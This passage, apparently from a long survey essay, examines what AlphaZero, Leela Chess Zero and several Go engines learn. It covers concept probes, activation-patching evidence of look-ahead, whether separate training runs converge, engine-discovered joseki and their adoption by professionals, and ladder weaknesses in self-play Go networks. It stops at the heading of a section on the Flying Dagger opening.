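Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics, which win material or give mate within a few moves, before it learned long-term positional play. To test this, he chose ten sharp and ten quiet openings, and the team had the versions play 1,000 games from each set. From 32,000 to 64,000 training steps, the program gained 365 Elo points in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones, a gap of 22. From 64,000 to 128,000 steps, it gained 152 and 123, a gap of 29. If the games are treated as independent, the standard errors of these gaps are about 18 and 12 points, so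 only the second gap is clearly larger than chance would produce. McGrath and colleagues call the evidence circumstantial. Even if tactics do come first, the method may be the reason, because the prior is nearly uniform early in training, so the search spreads its visits over many moves and cannot look far ahead.

### The repeated run

The original probing results come from a single training run, seed 3. In an appendix, McGrath and colleagues repeated the analysis on a second run, seed 1. They trained new probes on it for the same concepts and plotted the scores by block and training step. They report that the two sets of plots match, and elsewhere call the consistency remarkable. The comparison is visual, and they give no measure of similarity, such as the correlation between the two sets of scores or the largest difference for any concept.

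If the networks are numbered in the order of the columns in the paper's table of Ruy Lopez replies, these two preferred opposite replies. The same concepts would then have appeared at the same depth and the same time in both, despite their different openings. That would fit the idea that chess determines the basic concepts a network learns and that its preference among equally good moves is due to chance.

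A single repetition is weak evidence, since one match rules out only shares below about 5 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, assuming a fixed share of all runs would match the first. The roughly 200 concepts are not 200 separate confirmations, because they all come from the same two networks and many are variants of one another, such as the same score for White and for Black. Some are also so easy to read from the input that any network would pass the test for them.

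The two runs also had the same architecture, training settings and test positions. Their agreement shows that the random seed made little visible difference to these concepts, but it doesn't show whether another design would produce them. Other games and engines provide better evidence about that.

### From correlation to use

A high probe score shows that a concept correlates with the network's activations, not that the network uses the concept to choose its move. Stockfish's imbalance score, for example, rewards combinations such as a pair of bishops. Probes can recover it from AlphaZero's early blocks, but it has almost no weight in predicting the value estimate. A probe may also have found something else that usually accompanies the concept in human games.

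*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) applied similar probes to AlphaZero-style agents that an earlier project had built for Hex, which were smaller than DeepMind's AlphaZero. In Hex, two players place stones on a grid of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. As in chess, the networks learned to encode many concepts that human players use. The study also used behavioural tests to check whether the agents played in accordance with these concepts. The result extends the chess findings to a game with a different goal, although the agents still used the AlphaZero method.

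Changing a network's activations and observing the effect on its output gives stronger evidence that the network uses the information they encode. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, did this with Leela Chess Zero to test whether its policy network considers future moves within a single evaluation, before any tree search. The network they studied is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million weights. It represents the board as 64 units, one for each square, and passes information between squares through components called attention heads.

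The experiment starts with a puzzle that has one winning line. The researchers change the position slightly, for instance by shifting a piece, so that the winning move no longer works. They run the network on both positions, then run it on the original again with the activations at one square in one layer replaced by those from the altered position. If the probability of the correct move falls sharply, the network needed the information stored there.

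In the early layers, the square that differs between the two positions matters most, as expected. In the last layers, the winning move's destination matters most. In the middle layers, the destination of the player's following move also has an unusually large effect, although that move is still two turns away. The researchers also found an attention head that carries information from the square of this later move back to the square of the first. Blocking that single connection made the network much less likely to find the correct move.

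The puzzles were difficult ones that Leela could solve but weaker networks mostly could not, so the findings cover sharp tactical positions, not quiet ones. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several lines, as a search would. They could not fully describe its algorithm.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied puzzles with two promising continuations and found that disturbing the squares that matter for one often made the network switch to the other. Cruz also traced the look-ahead further, to the fifth and seventh moves of a line, counting both players' moves. The evidence for the seventh move is weak because a probe recovers its destination with low accuracy, though better than from a network with random weights.

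How the network looks ahead depends on the puzzle. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. When the first three moves all go to different squares, no single head has a large effect. Cruz also found that probes can read the opponent's replies from the activations, but replacing the activations at the squares of those replies has no significant direct effect on the chosen move. A probe's success therefore does not show that the network uses the information.

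Even real look-ahead does not always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests on "forgotten" puzzles, where the network finds the solution partway through its computation but outputs a different move. It concludes that the look-ahead works normally in these puzzles, but learned preferences for certain moves override it.

AlphaZero and this version of Leela came from different teams and have different architectures, but both appear to compute the consequences of moves within the network. The evidence for AlphaZero comes from probes and covers threats one move ahead, while the evidence for Leela comes from interventions and covers longer lines. The two networks may have acquired the same ability but use different mechanisms.

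### Concepts that grandmasters did not have

Probing for human concepts leaves out anything that AlphaZero knows and people do not. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such knowledge by comparing lines that AlphaZero's search chose with lines that it rejected. Let z⁺_t be the activations t moves into the chosen line and z⁻_t those at the same point of the rejected one. The method searches for a sparse vector v for which

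vᵀz⁺_t ≥ vᵀz⁻_t at every step t.

The vector is a candidate for a concept that AlphaZero's plan increases. Reversing the inequality finds concepts that the plan avoids.

Many such vectors are useless or already familiar, so the team filtered them twice. For the first filter, they looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the same moves as the final version in positions illustrating a vector's concept. This requirement eliminated 97.6 per cent of the vectors. For the rest, they trained the earlier version on some of those positions and tested it on others. Training on a useful concept should help it more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

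The second filter measured novelty. The team tried to reconstruct each vector from activation patterns in human games and from those in AlphaZero's own games. They kept the vector only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction. This filter removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining vectors.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. Each improved by one to five puzzles. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

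In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop directly to e3. AlphaZero first put it on g5, where Black would attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, which makes a later queen sacrifice work.

The result is promising, but the sample is tiny. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may also have encouraged the players to look for strange moves in general. No comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero moves.

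The study provides much less evidence about convergence, because it does not test whether another training run develops the same unfamiliar concepts. It shows only that an earlier version of AlphaZero and, to some extent, people can learn them from a later version. The concepts come from the late stages of training and from the last layers, where the resemblance between runs is least well established, so they could vary more between runs than piece values do.

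### Familiar concepts in unfamiliar positions

If a network has learned a general concept, a probe for it should also work in positions unlike those of ordinary games. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* using Chess960, a variant that shuffles each side's back row at the start, making memorised openings useless.

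The network in the study is a transformer with 270 million weights that learned to predict Stockfish's evaluations of moves rather than learning through self-play. It plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level without search, but its Chess960 play is much closer to amateur level. Any human concepts inside it could have come from Stockfish, so the study cannot show what self-play alone produces.

The team used six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to drive away). They trained probes on expert-labelled positions from ordinary chess and tested them on 240 new Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept. The best probe's accuracy fell from 83.6 to 72.4 per cent for knight outposts. For control of the centre, it fell from 77.2 to 72.9 per cent. The abstract reports a general drop of 10 to 20 per cent, but the drops in the paper's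 results range from about 1 to 12 percentage points across all concepts and probes.

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies more on memorised patterns than on abstract understanding. The drop is consistent with that, but the probe could also have caused it, because it was trained on ordinary positions and may have learned features that accompany the concept only there. Probes trained only on Chess960 often did even worse. The team takes this as a sign that these positions are harder for the network, but the probes had few training examples, which may also explain the result.

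The study also found that accuracy declined with depth, from around 80 to 85 per cent for the clearest concepts in the early layers to between 50 and 65 per cent by layer 15 of 18, where guessing would score 50 per cent. In AlphaZero, the scores for threats and Stockfish's material evaluation also fall in the later blocks, but many others stay level. Both networks may use human concepts as an intermediate step in choosing a move, with the later layers reorganising the information to produce their outputs.

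### Do different networks learn the same representations?

The chess results bear on a general claim that separately trained neural networks tend to represent their subject in similar ways. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the best-known version, the Platonic representation hypothesis, in 2024. They argue that as networks become more capable, their representations approach a shared model of the world that produced the data. In their experiments, vision networks that did well on more tasks resembled one another more closely, and better language models were more similar to vision networks. But the similarity between language and vision networks reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the team left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

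Their measure avoids a weakness of probes. Suppose the activations of one network are a reversible linear mixture of another's, z_B = M z_A. A concept with weights w in the first network then has weights (M⁻¹)ᵀw in the second, and a probe without a sparsity penalty scores equally well on both, even if no single activation matches. The opposite problem is more serious. Two networks can score the same on every concept in a list and differ in everything else. Huh and colleagues instead compare which inputs each network treats as similar. For chess, one would find the k positions closest to position i in each network, call these sets A_i and B_i, and average their overlap over N positions:

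m = (1/N) Σ |A_i ∩ B_i| / k.

A value of 1 means that both networks always pick the same neighbours. No list of human concepts is necessary.

The best evidence that self-play engines converge concerns quantities close to the rules: piece values, attacked squares, and immediate threats. Any strong network needs these, and the team found them in both AlphaZero runs it probed. But the depth at which a network uses a concept can vary. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, which imitates human players of a chosen rating. Raising that rating from 700 to 2,500, without changing any weights, moved the computation behind knight forks about 0.9 layers deeper in the eight-layer network. Maia-3 learned from human games, so this result isn't evidence about self-play, but it shows that two networks could use the same concept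 in different layers.

A shared representation can also be wrong, as the flawed concept of liberties in Go engines shows. A direct test in chess would give the same positions to several AlphaZero runs, including runs that disagree about the Ruy Lopez, and compare their neighbours at every depth. DeepMind has not released the weights, and McGrath and colleagues describe sharing them as technically infeasible. Leela Chess Zero's networks are public, so outside researchers could make the comparison there if they choose networks from separate training runs.

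## The openings that Go engines found without human games

Separate Go engines have the most room to differ in the opening, because the result is hundreds of moves away and many early moves may be equally good. Strong players still tend to think that AlphaGo Zero, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and KataGo open in much the same way. There are counts that could confirm this for only a few sequences, so the comparison rests largely on those players' judgement.

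### Corner sequences and the 3-3 invasion

Players usually begin in the corners, where the edges of the board help enclose territory. They name a corner point by its distance from the two nearest edges, so the 4-4 point is on the fourth line from both edges and the 3-3 point is on the third. A stone on the third line is good for securing territory, while one on the fourth line has more influence, meaning it helps its owner in later fighting nearby. Over the centuries, players have worked out standard corner sequences, called joseki, that normally give both sides an acceptable result.

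A stone on the 4-4 point leaves the corner open. In the 3-3 invasion, the opponent plays on the 3-3 point and takes the corner as territory, while the owner of the 4-4 stone builds a wall facing the rest of the board. Players long thought this exchange was bad for the invader early in the game, because a wall is most useful when the board around it is still empty.

DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo played the invasion early anyway. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Hui, 2017) explains that AlphaGo left out the last few exchanges of the textbook sequence, which make the corner safe but also strengthen the opponent's wall. Its corner stayed slightly insecure, but AlphaGo could still escape along the side or finish the sequence later, and the opponent got only moderate influence. By April 2017, at least one professional had tried the idea in an official game.

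That version of AlphaGo had first trained on human games, so it could have learned the basic invasion from them and then improved it, but AlphaGo Zero trained without human games.

### What AlphaGo Zero found and dropped

Silver and colleagues tracked corner sequences through AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, treating rotated and reflected versions as the same. They name five human joseki that the program discovered: the small avalanche, the knight's move pincer, the attach and draw back, the 5-3 point press, and a pincer followed by a move at the 3-3 point. They date each discovery to the sequence's first occurrence in self-play, but a single occurrence in 4.9 million games shows little, so their charts of how often each sequence occurred are more informative. All five remained rare, never exceeding 0.4 per cent on the charts.

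The paper doesn't report how many other professional joseki the team looked for, so the five joseki don't give a success rate. They do show that a program given only the rules can discover long, specific sequences that humans play.

The team also identified the sequence that the program played most often at different stages. After 10 hours it was a weak corner move, probably a stone on the 1-1 point, the corner of the board. After 47 hours it was the 3-3 invasion. The program later preferred a variation that professionals had not known.

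These changes make comparisons between engines harder. If one engine favours the 3-3 invasion and another favours a later variation, the second may simply have trained for longer. The timeline covers only one run, and the paper has no matching timeline for the larger network, so it doesn't show whether that second run settled on the same new variation.

### The other engines

The best evidence about Leela Zero is the ranking of corner patterns described earlier, in which the 3-3 invasion fell from first place in May 2018. If ELF OpenGo's games caused that fall, ELF OpenGo must have played the invasion less often than Leela Zero did, so the two engines had different preferences before they shared any data.

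In the ELF OpenGo paper, Tian and colleagues measured how often the team's earlier prototype predicted the moves in the new network's self-play games, separately for moves 1 to 60, 61 to 120 and 121 to 180. Agreement on the opening moves rose more slowly during training, and the three stages levelled off at different rates. The team attributes this to early positions being more ambiguous. This is the closest these papers come to comparing two Go training runs, although the prototype's code changed during its training and the paper does not count joseki.

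Tian and colleagues also found that the network predicted about 46 per cent of the moves in 1,000 professional games from 2011 to 2015. AlphaGo Zero's networks did slightly better on a different set of professional games. These figures are weak evidence of whether the engines agree with each other, because two engines that each match the professionals in just under half of the positions could, in principle, never choose the same move.

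Wu does not compare KataGo's joseki with those of other engines either. More recently, *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) compared KataGo's and Leela Zero's estimates of who would own each empty point in 50 positions from AlphaGo's games against professionals. The correlations were mostly between 0.70 and 0.98, and they were lower earlier in the game. Even where the engines differed most, they broadly agreed on which groups were alive and where the main boundaries were. Engines that agree on territory and the status of groups can still choose different joseki.

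| Engine | Rules and komi in self-play | Aim | Published evidence on openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Tromp-Taylor, 7.5 | Winning | Frequencies of 11 corner sequences in one run |
| ELF OpenGo | Tromp-Taylor, 7.5 | Winning | Match rates with a prototype and with professionals; 20 million released games |
| Leela Zero | Tromp-Taylor, 7.5 | Winning | A ranking of corner patterns for successive networks |
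| KataGo | Varied | Winning, plus a smaller reward for points | Opening books for small boards |

Tromp-Taylor is a form of the Chinese rules that a computer can apply without judging which stones are dead. Anyone could repeat DeepMind's count of corner sequences using ELF OpenGo's released games.

### Best moves, shared design or shared data

Engines might open alike because the moves are objectively best, because they share a design, or because they share data. Shared data is the easiest explanation to test. Wu heard from some of Leela Zero's developers that training on ELF games began at around network LZ132. If earlier Leela Zero networks open like KataGo and ELF OpenGo, shared data cannot be the reason. Shared data is already an unlikely explanation for the 3-3 invasion, because both AlphaGo Zero and the early Leela Zero favoured it while learning only from their own games.

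The design could still explain the shared openings, since Leela Zero was a close copy of AlphaGo Zero. To test whether a preference comes from the design or from Go itself, a team could first train one system with several random seeds, as McGrath and colleagues did in chess. If the runs split between two joseki, the choice between them is due to chance. If the runs agree, the team could then change the network, the search or the training target. A preference comes from the design if it disappears after such a change, and more likely from Go if it survives many of them.

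Proving that a corner sequence is best on the full board is infeasible because it would require searching to the end of the game. Researchers can instead start many games from each alternative and estimate how many points it loses relative to the sequence the engines choose. If every alternative loses a point or more, the quality of the chosen sequence is enough to explain the engines' agreement. If several alternatives lose nothing, something else must explain why all the engines choose the same one.

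Human players had found the same five joseki long before AlphaGo Zero did. AlphaGo Zero had no human games to copy, and humans don't share its convolutional network or training loop, so the best explanation for the agreement is that the moves are good. The early 3-3 invasion lacks this support because human players had considered and rejected it.

### A test on a small board

On a 9 by 9 board, engines can analyse openings much more deeply. KataGo's *9x9 Highlights and Discoveries* describes opening books that the project built by searching with a network specially trained for that size. The 4-4, 5-5, 4-5 and 3-5 points all appear to be optimal first moves. With best play, each leaves Black ahead by 7 points before komi under Chinese-style scoring, or 6 under Japanese rules.

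Strong engines most often choose 4-4 and almost never 3-5, although all four moves have the same theoretical result. The site suggests that 3-5 leaves Black with a mild disadvantage and therefore requires more precise play later. This explanation fits self-play training, in which a theoretically sound move that is hard to follow up gets a lower value. Many engines could thus agree on 4-4 even if it is not the only best move.

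The books also show how provisional such judgements are. Earlier KataGo networks initially rated a first move at the 3-4 point poorly but, after long analysis, rated it playable. The specially trained network then found a new reply that seems to win for White. According to the site, this is far from certain, and the books probably contain other deep mistakes. An older book from the program CrazyStone shares many of the main lines but differs at many other points. KataGo enlarged its 9 by 9 books by about 70 per cent in February 2026, partly to correct blind spots. The 7 by 7 books may be close to perfect.

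### Rules, komi and the training target

The scoring method affects how many moves are equally good. Under Chinese-style scoring, the margin normally changes in steps of two, so a one-point mistake often doesn't change it. Under Japanese rules, the margin can change by a single point. In one line after the 5-5 opening on the 9 by 9 board, White has 14 or 15 apparently optimal replies under Chinese-style scoring but 8 under Japanese rules. An engine trained under Chinese-style scoring has more equally good moves to choose from, so its choice depends more on chance.

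Scoring and komi cannot explain any differences between AlphaGo Zero, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, which all trained with the same settings. They might explain some of KataGo's differences, because KataGo trained with a range of both. The project found that komi can change which openings KataGo favors. On the 9 by 9 board, some versions favor the 5-5 opening when komi is so high that Black is behind, but avoid it when komi is low enough that Black is ahead. One possible reason is that 5-5 leads to complicated play, which helps the side that needs to catch up.

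On the full board, engines generally evaluate a komi of 7.5 as slightly favouring White. Cerioli and colleagues report that KataGo gave Black about a 40 per cent chance of winning at the start of one AlphaGo game. Engines that always train with this komi therefore learn to play Black from slightly behind, which could push them towards the same style.

KataGo's other major difference is that it also tries to win by more points. It adds a score term to the usual value of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss:

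u_score = c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀) / 19).

Here x is the final margin, x₀ is the margin the network expects at the start of the search, and c fell from 0.5 to 0.3 during training. When c is 0.5, one extra point near x₀ adds at most 0.017. A win and a loss are 2 apart, so this is equivalent to less than one percentage point of winning probability.

In a balanced opening, an extra point also improves the chance of winning, so the two aims usually favour the same move. They conflict mainly when one side is far ahead. The score term probably narrows the range of moves KataGo searches more than it changes the moves it ranks highest. When Wu removed the term in a shorter training run, the search spread its visits over more moves.

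KataGo's self-play also included openings that its search would not have chosen. In 5 per cent of games, usually within the first ten or twenty turns, the program picked between 3 and 10 random candidate moves and played the one its network rated highest. It then adjusted komi to compensate for any loss and continued normally. KataGo therefore kept training on unusual joseki that another engine might have stopped playing. If it still favours the same openings as other engines, a lack of training on the alternatives is less likely to be the reason.

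Cerioli and colleagues found larger differences in style between Leela Zero's self-play games and 200 computer tournament games. The tournament engines played further from the previous move, closer to the edge and less often in contact with the opponent's stones. But they ranged from amateur to superhuman strength, so many games were mismatches. KataGo produced a similar effect when it played with 1,000 visits against itself with 2. The gaps in strength may therefore explain this contrast in style better than differences in how the engines play openings.

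### How professionals changed

Human openings had changed many times before engines became strong. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) covers 118,348 human games from 1600 to 2024. Openings on the 3-4 point were common in Japan for hundreds of years. Around 1985, games in which both players began on 4-4 points in adjacent corners suddenly became popular. Opening on the 4-4 point, which makes 3-3 invasions possible, was therefore well established by the time AlphaGo appeared.

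Beheim's main analysis concerns the first two moves. Allowing for symmetry there are 16,902 possible pairs, but the games contain only 256, and eight of those account for 90 per cent of games. The variety was lowest in 2012, before AlphaGo, and rose moderately after 2016. To measure the rate of change, Beheim compared each year's distribution P with the previous year's, Q, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

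JSD(P‖Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q)/2.

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence used earlier for chess openings. Comparing each year's distribution with M, the average of the two, keeps the result finite even if a move appears in only one year. The measure rose sharply in 2018 and then returned to its pre-AlphaGo level, and moves 3 to 5 followed the same pattern. Beheim concludes that the disruption was modest and short-lived.

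That conclusion needs care, because a low divergence means that this year's openings resemble last year's, not that players have gone back to the openings of 2015. The study could also miss changes in the corners, since many joseki begin after the fifth move. A recent review, *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), instead takes the study as evidence that variety was already falling before superhuman engines existed, as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones. Blaming AI for uniform openings therefore requires separating the engines' influence from the faster spread of information.

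Studies that compare whole openings with engine moves find a larger effect. *PGD* (2022), a dataset of professional games, shows that after 2016 the share of moves matching an engine's choice grew sharply in the first 50 moves and much less later in the game. The average mistake also became smaller. *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)* (2022) reports the same pattern, though the two datasets probably share many games. Both papers attribute the change to players imitating engines. Imitation is easier in the opening, which players can memorise, than in the middlegame, where positions are usually new.

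Facebook AI Research (2019) used ELF OpenGo to analyse 87,000 professional games from 1700 to 2018 and found that agreement between the players' moves and the engine's rose suddenly in 2016. Neither ELF OpenGo nor Leela Zero existed then, so professionals could study AlphaGo's games but could not yet train with engines of this kind at home. The team calls the link to AI inconclusive. By 2019, however, an official of the Korea Baduk Association (baduk is Go) said that almost every competitive professional in Korea used ELF OpenGo to analyse games. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), which covers 357 Korean professionals, reports that they used to learn by reviewing top players' games and discussing them with one another, and later learned from engines instead.

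### Learning to leave the board unsettled

Cerioli and colleagues looked for a change that no list of opening moves would reveal. Their measure, which they call tension, is high when many parts of the board depend on one another. It starts from KataGo's estimate of who will own each point. The program divides the board into groups of stones and contested empty areas, then adds a stone at a random point and records how the expected ownership of each part changes. Two parts i and j have a link of strength

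w(i, j) = F(d) · |average of Δ_i Δ_j| · √(E_i E_j) / 19.

Δ is the average change in ownership over several such trials, and F(d) decreases as the distance between the parts increases. E depends on a group's liberties or an area's size. The tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of all these links. It is high when many strong links connect, so that one move can affect several fights.

The team added up the average tension over the first 200 moves for professional games from 1980 to 2026, with about 150 games for each four-year period. This total was fairly stable until about 2008, then rose to a peak in 2016 to 2019 and has since stayed above its old level. The tension in recent professional games is close to Leela Zero's, which is slightly higher at the middlegame peak. Better play in general does not explain the rise, because higher-ranked human players have less tension in their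 games than lower-ranked ones.

Cerioli and colleagues conclude that professionals learned from engines to handle more complicated positions. The timing only partly supports this, since the rise in complexity began eight years before AlphaGo. They note that earlier search programs such as Crazy Stone were appearing then, but offer no direct evidence that professionals learned this style from them. Recent professionals also differ from engines in where they place their stones. They play slightly closer to the previous move than their predecessors did, and more often in contact with enemy stones, while the tournament engines do the opposite. Professionals also still make more errors as fights accumulate, whereas the engines' error rate stays low.

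### Why imitation is not independent evidence

If three engines prefer a new joseki and 500 professionals adopt it after studying with one of them, the professionals' adoption doesn't further confirm the engines' choice, because they would probably have adopted a different joseki if that engine had preferred it.

A joseki's survival in professional play is weak evidence that its moves are best. Professionals test moves in serious games and would probably drop a joseki that kept losing, but they also follow authority. Beheim describes a White reply in one opening that had become increasingly popular by the early 1990s and had a respectable win rate. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the century, called it poor, and professionals soon stopped playing it. An engine that almost everyone consults has at least as much authority as he had. Players who check a joseki with the same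 engine that recommended it do not get an independent second opinion.

Human games from before 2016 were not influenced by AlphaGo. Their agreement with AlphaGo Zero on five joseki, and with ELF OpenGo on nearly half of all moves, is therefore evidence that humans and engines arrived at the same moves independently. Professionals took up the early 3-3 invasion only after AlphaGo played it, so independent evidence for that move has to come from other engines.

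## Two early weaknesses of Go engines, ladders and the Flying Dagger opening

Go engines may share an opening because its moves are good, but a mistake they share must have another explanation. Players and developers noticed two such mistakes in early self-play engines, one involving ladders and the other the Flying Dagger. A ladder is a capturing sequence that is among the first things beginners learn, and the Flying Dagger is a corner opening with unusually many difficult variations.

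### A chase across the board

A ladder begins when the attacker reduces a defender's stone to one liberty, a threat called atari. The defender extends by placing another stone on that liberty, which gives the pair two liberties. The attacker fills one of them, putting the pair in atari, and the defender extends again. Each extension turns a corner, so the chase crosses the board diagonally in a staircase shape. At the edge, the defender can no longer gain a second liberty, and the attacker captures the whole group.

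If one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, already stands in the ladder's path, the chased group connects to it and escapes. The attacker is left with a long trail of weak stones that the defender can attack two at a time. A single stone in the opposite corner can therefore decide whether starting the ladder is an excellent move or a disaster. Since neither side has much choice along the way, a beginner can trace the diagonal by eye and check what it meets.

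A convolutional network has to do this in small steps, because its filters combine each point with its eight neighbours, so information travels one point per layer. Wu, discussing another weakness, points out that the layers do not share weights. Each layer must therefore learn its own version of the rule for continuing the chase.

Tree search could make up for this by playing the ladder out, but that takes many visits. A ladder across the whole board lasts about 60 moves, and each visit deepens the tree by at most one move. The search also tries other moves at every step. If 90 per cent of visits continue the ladder at each move, only about three of 1,600 visits (1,600 × 0.9⁶⁰) reach the end. If 80 per cent do, the search needs about 650,000 visits for one to reach the end.

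Self-play may not correct an engine's inability to read ladders. In *Leela Zero Stuck*, the forum user moha argues that such an engine has no incentive to avoid ladders, because its opponent cannot read them either.

### Ladders in ELF OpenGo's training

Tian and colleagues tracked this weakness through ELF OpenGo's main training run. They had entered their earlier prototype on a public server where Go programs play each other, and collected 100 of the server's games that contained ladders. From each game they took the position that decided the ladder, then rotated and reflected it to get eight versions, for a total of 800 test positions. They then measured how often networks from different stages of training chose the mistaken move.

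The mistake rate went up and down throughout the run, but it generally fell while the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, stayed constant. The team cut the learning rate tenfold after 500,000 training steps and again after a million. Each time, ladder play got worse before it recovered. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 visits usually helped, but the engine still made mistakes late in training. The team concluded that it never fully mastered ladders.

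The test uses decisive positions from games that contained ladders, so its mistake rate doesn't show how often ladders made ELF OpenGo lose. The prototype's matches against four leading professionals give some idea of how much the weakness mattered in play. Its estimated chance of winning sometimes dropped suddenly, which Tian and colleagues attribute to weaknesses such as ladders. The professionals gained an advantage at these points but could not keep it, and the prototype won all 20 games.

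The team suspects that convolutional networks lack a built-in tendency towards the right solution and memorise particular ladders instead. The fluctuations are consistent with this, but the test did not examine what the network computes. DeepMind had already seen a similar weakness in AlphaGo Zero, which learned to handle ladders only very late in training.

### Seven Leela Zero networks and one broken ladder

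Leela Zero's public networks can be compared across several sizes. In *How LZ reads out ladders* (2020), the Australian amateur xela gave seven of them two versions of a position, with the same corner but different stones elsewhere on the board. White could start a working ladder in one version, but in the other Black had a ladder breaker in the opposite corner, so starting the ladder was a mistake. Each network had 2,000 visits.

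| Network | Blocks | Prior of the ladder move when it works | Prior when it is broken | Visits to the broken ladder | Move chosen when it is broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LZ-45 | 5 | 28% | 29% | 239 | Another move |
| LZ-57 | 5 | 54% | 57% | 494 | Another move |
| LZ-91 | 6 | 53% | 54% | 494 | Another move |
| LZ-116 | 10 | 50% | 47% | 1,852 | The ladder |
| LZ-157 | 15 | 88% | 93% | 1,983 | The ladder |
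| LZ-173 | 20 | 78% | 82% | 1,943 | The ladder |
| LZ-258 | 40 | 97% | 3% | 4 | Another move, probably the best |

In the first six networks, the prior hardly depended on whether the ladder worked. The three smallest avoided starting the broken ladder only because their search went far enough to find a better move. The next three all started it, although they were much stronger players overall.

LZ-116's search shows how this happened. After White started the ladder, the network gave Black's escape a prior of only 6 per cent, and the search gave it 34 visits. Those visits followed the chase for several moves but did not reach the breaker. At that point the network still put White's chance of winning at 79 per cent, so the search stopped exploring the escape.

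Distance cannot explain the failure, because the ladder breaker was 12 lines from White's first ladder move and the network's ten blocks, with two layers of filters each, can carry information across 20 lines. LZ-116 also had not learned the mistake from ELF OpenGo, because it predates Leela Zero's training on ELF games.

The 40-block network told the two positions apart without reading the ladder. But it had also trained for longer than the others, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of size and training. One pair of positions is also a small sample. Uberdude suggested moving the breaker sideways one point at a time to check whether the network had worked out the ladder's path or had only learned that a stone in that corner usually helps.

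Another contributor, ez4u, found a related position that an even later network, LZ-266, misplayed. White has started a working ladder, and Black answers with a distant move that breaks it. LZ-266 chose a local reply that did not repair the ladder. Only three of its 1.3 million visits had tried Black's escape. When ez4u played the escape on the board, the network's estimate for White began to fall within about 2,000 visits. The value estimate could thus reflect the problem, but the prior had kept the search from exploring the escape.

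Uberdude recalls that, around the time of LZ-157, Leela Zero tended to treat ladders as working, whereas ELF OpenGo tended to treat them as failing. This is a player's recollection, not a measurement. If it is right, the two engines shared a difficulty with ladders but erred in opposite directions, and training on ELF's games did not give Leela Zero ELF's bias.

### How Leela Zero recognises a ladder breaker

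In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023), Haoxing Du examined how Leela Zero's 40-block network evaluates ladders without search. Du made 50 pairs of artificial positions that differed only in whether they contained a ladder breaker. The network typically gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of 39.7 per cent without the breaker and 3.4 per cent with it.

To find where the network computes this difference, Du replaced activations from the position without a breaker with those from the other, the technique that Jenner and colleagues later used on Leela Chess Zero. The measure of each replacement's effect was

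effect = (ℓ_patched − ℓ_clear) / (ℓ_broken − ℓ_clear),

where ℓ is the average logarithm of the ladder move's probability. The subscripts refer to the altered run, the position without a breaker and the position with one. An effect of 0 means that the replaced activations do not matter, and an effect of 1 means that they account for the whole difference.

The network has 256 channels, each a grid of 361 numbers that covers the board. Replacing channel 118 alone in the first five blocks had an effect of 0.799, compared with 0.157 for the next most important channel. On Du's figures, an effect of 0.799 is enough to lower the probability from 39.7 to about 5.6 per cent. The network also computed its assessment almost as early as the filters allow, since in one example information about the breaker's position needed at least four blocks to reach the ladder move.

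A signal this compact suggests that the 40-block network learned more than a collection of memorised ladders. This finding doesn't refute Tian and colleagues' explanation, because ELF OpenGo's network had only half as many blocks and Du's positions used the simplest kind of breaker, a lone stone on the path. Direction makes no difference to a ladder under the rules, yet even the 40-block network learned a separate mechanism for each of the four diagonal directions instead of a single rule, and Du traced only one of these mechanisms.

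### KataGo's ladder inputs

Du chose Leela Zero because KataGo would have made the question uninteresting. Ordinary code works out simple ladders first and gives KataGo's network the answer. A passage from Wu's paper that a contributor quotes in *A very simple game* lists the network's additional inputs as liberties, ladders, regions that are safe even if their owner passes, and a detail of komi. One ladder input marks the points where a move would catch the opponent in a ladder.

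Reading a ladder is easy for ordinary code. The attacker has at most two ways to give atari, and the defender usually has one way to escape, so the program can follow the chase to the end without considering the rest of the board. The original AlphaGo got its ladder information from separate code of this kind, but AlphaGo Zero, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero did not use any.

An engine needs information about ladders throughout its search. *Deep learning and ladder blindness* includes a warning that a fix that checks ladders only near the current position leaves those deeper in the search unsolved. KataGo avoids this problem because its network receives ladder information as input with every position it evaluates. In ez4u's position, KataGo with a 15-block network needed only 252 visits to deal with the broken ladder that LZ-266 had missed after 1.3 million. The two engines differ in many other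 ways, so this isn't a controlled test of the inputs, but it is the result we would expect if the inputs worked.

### The Flying Dagger

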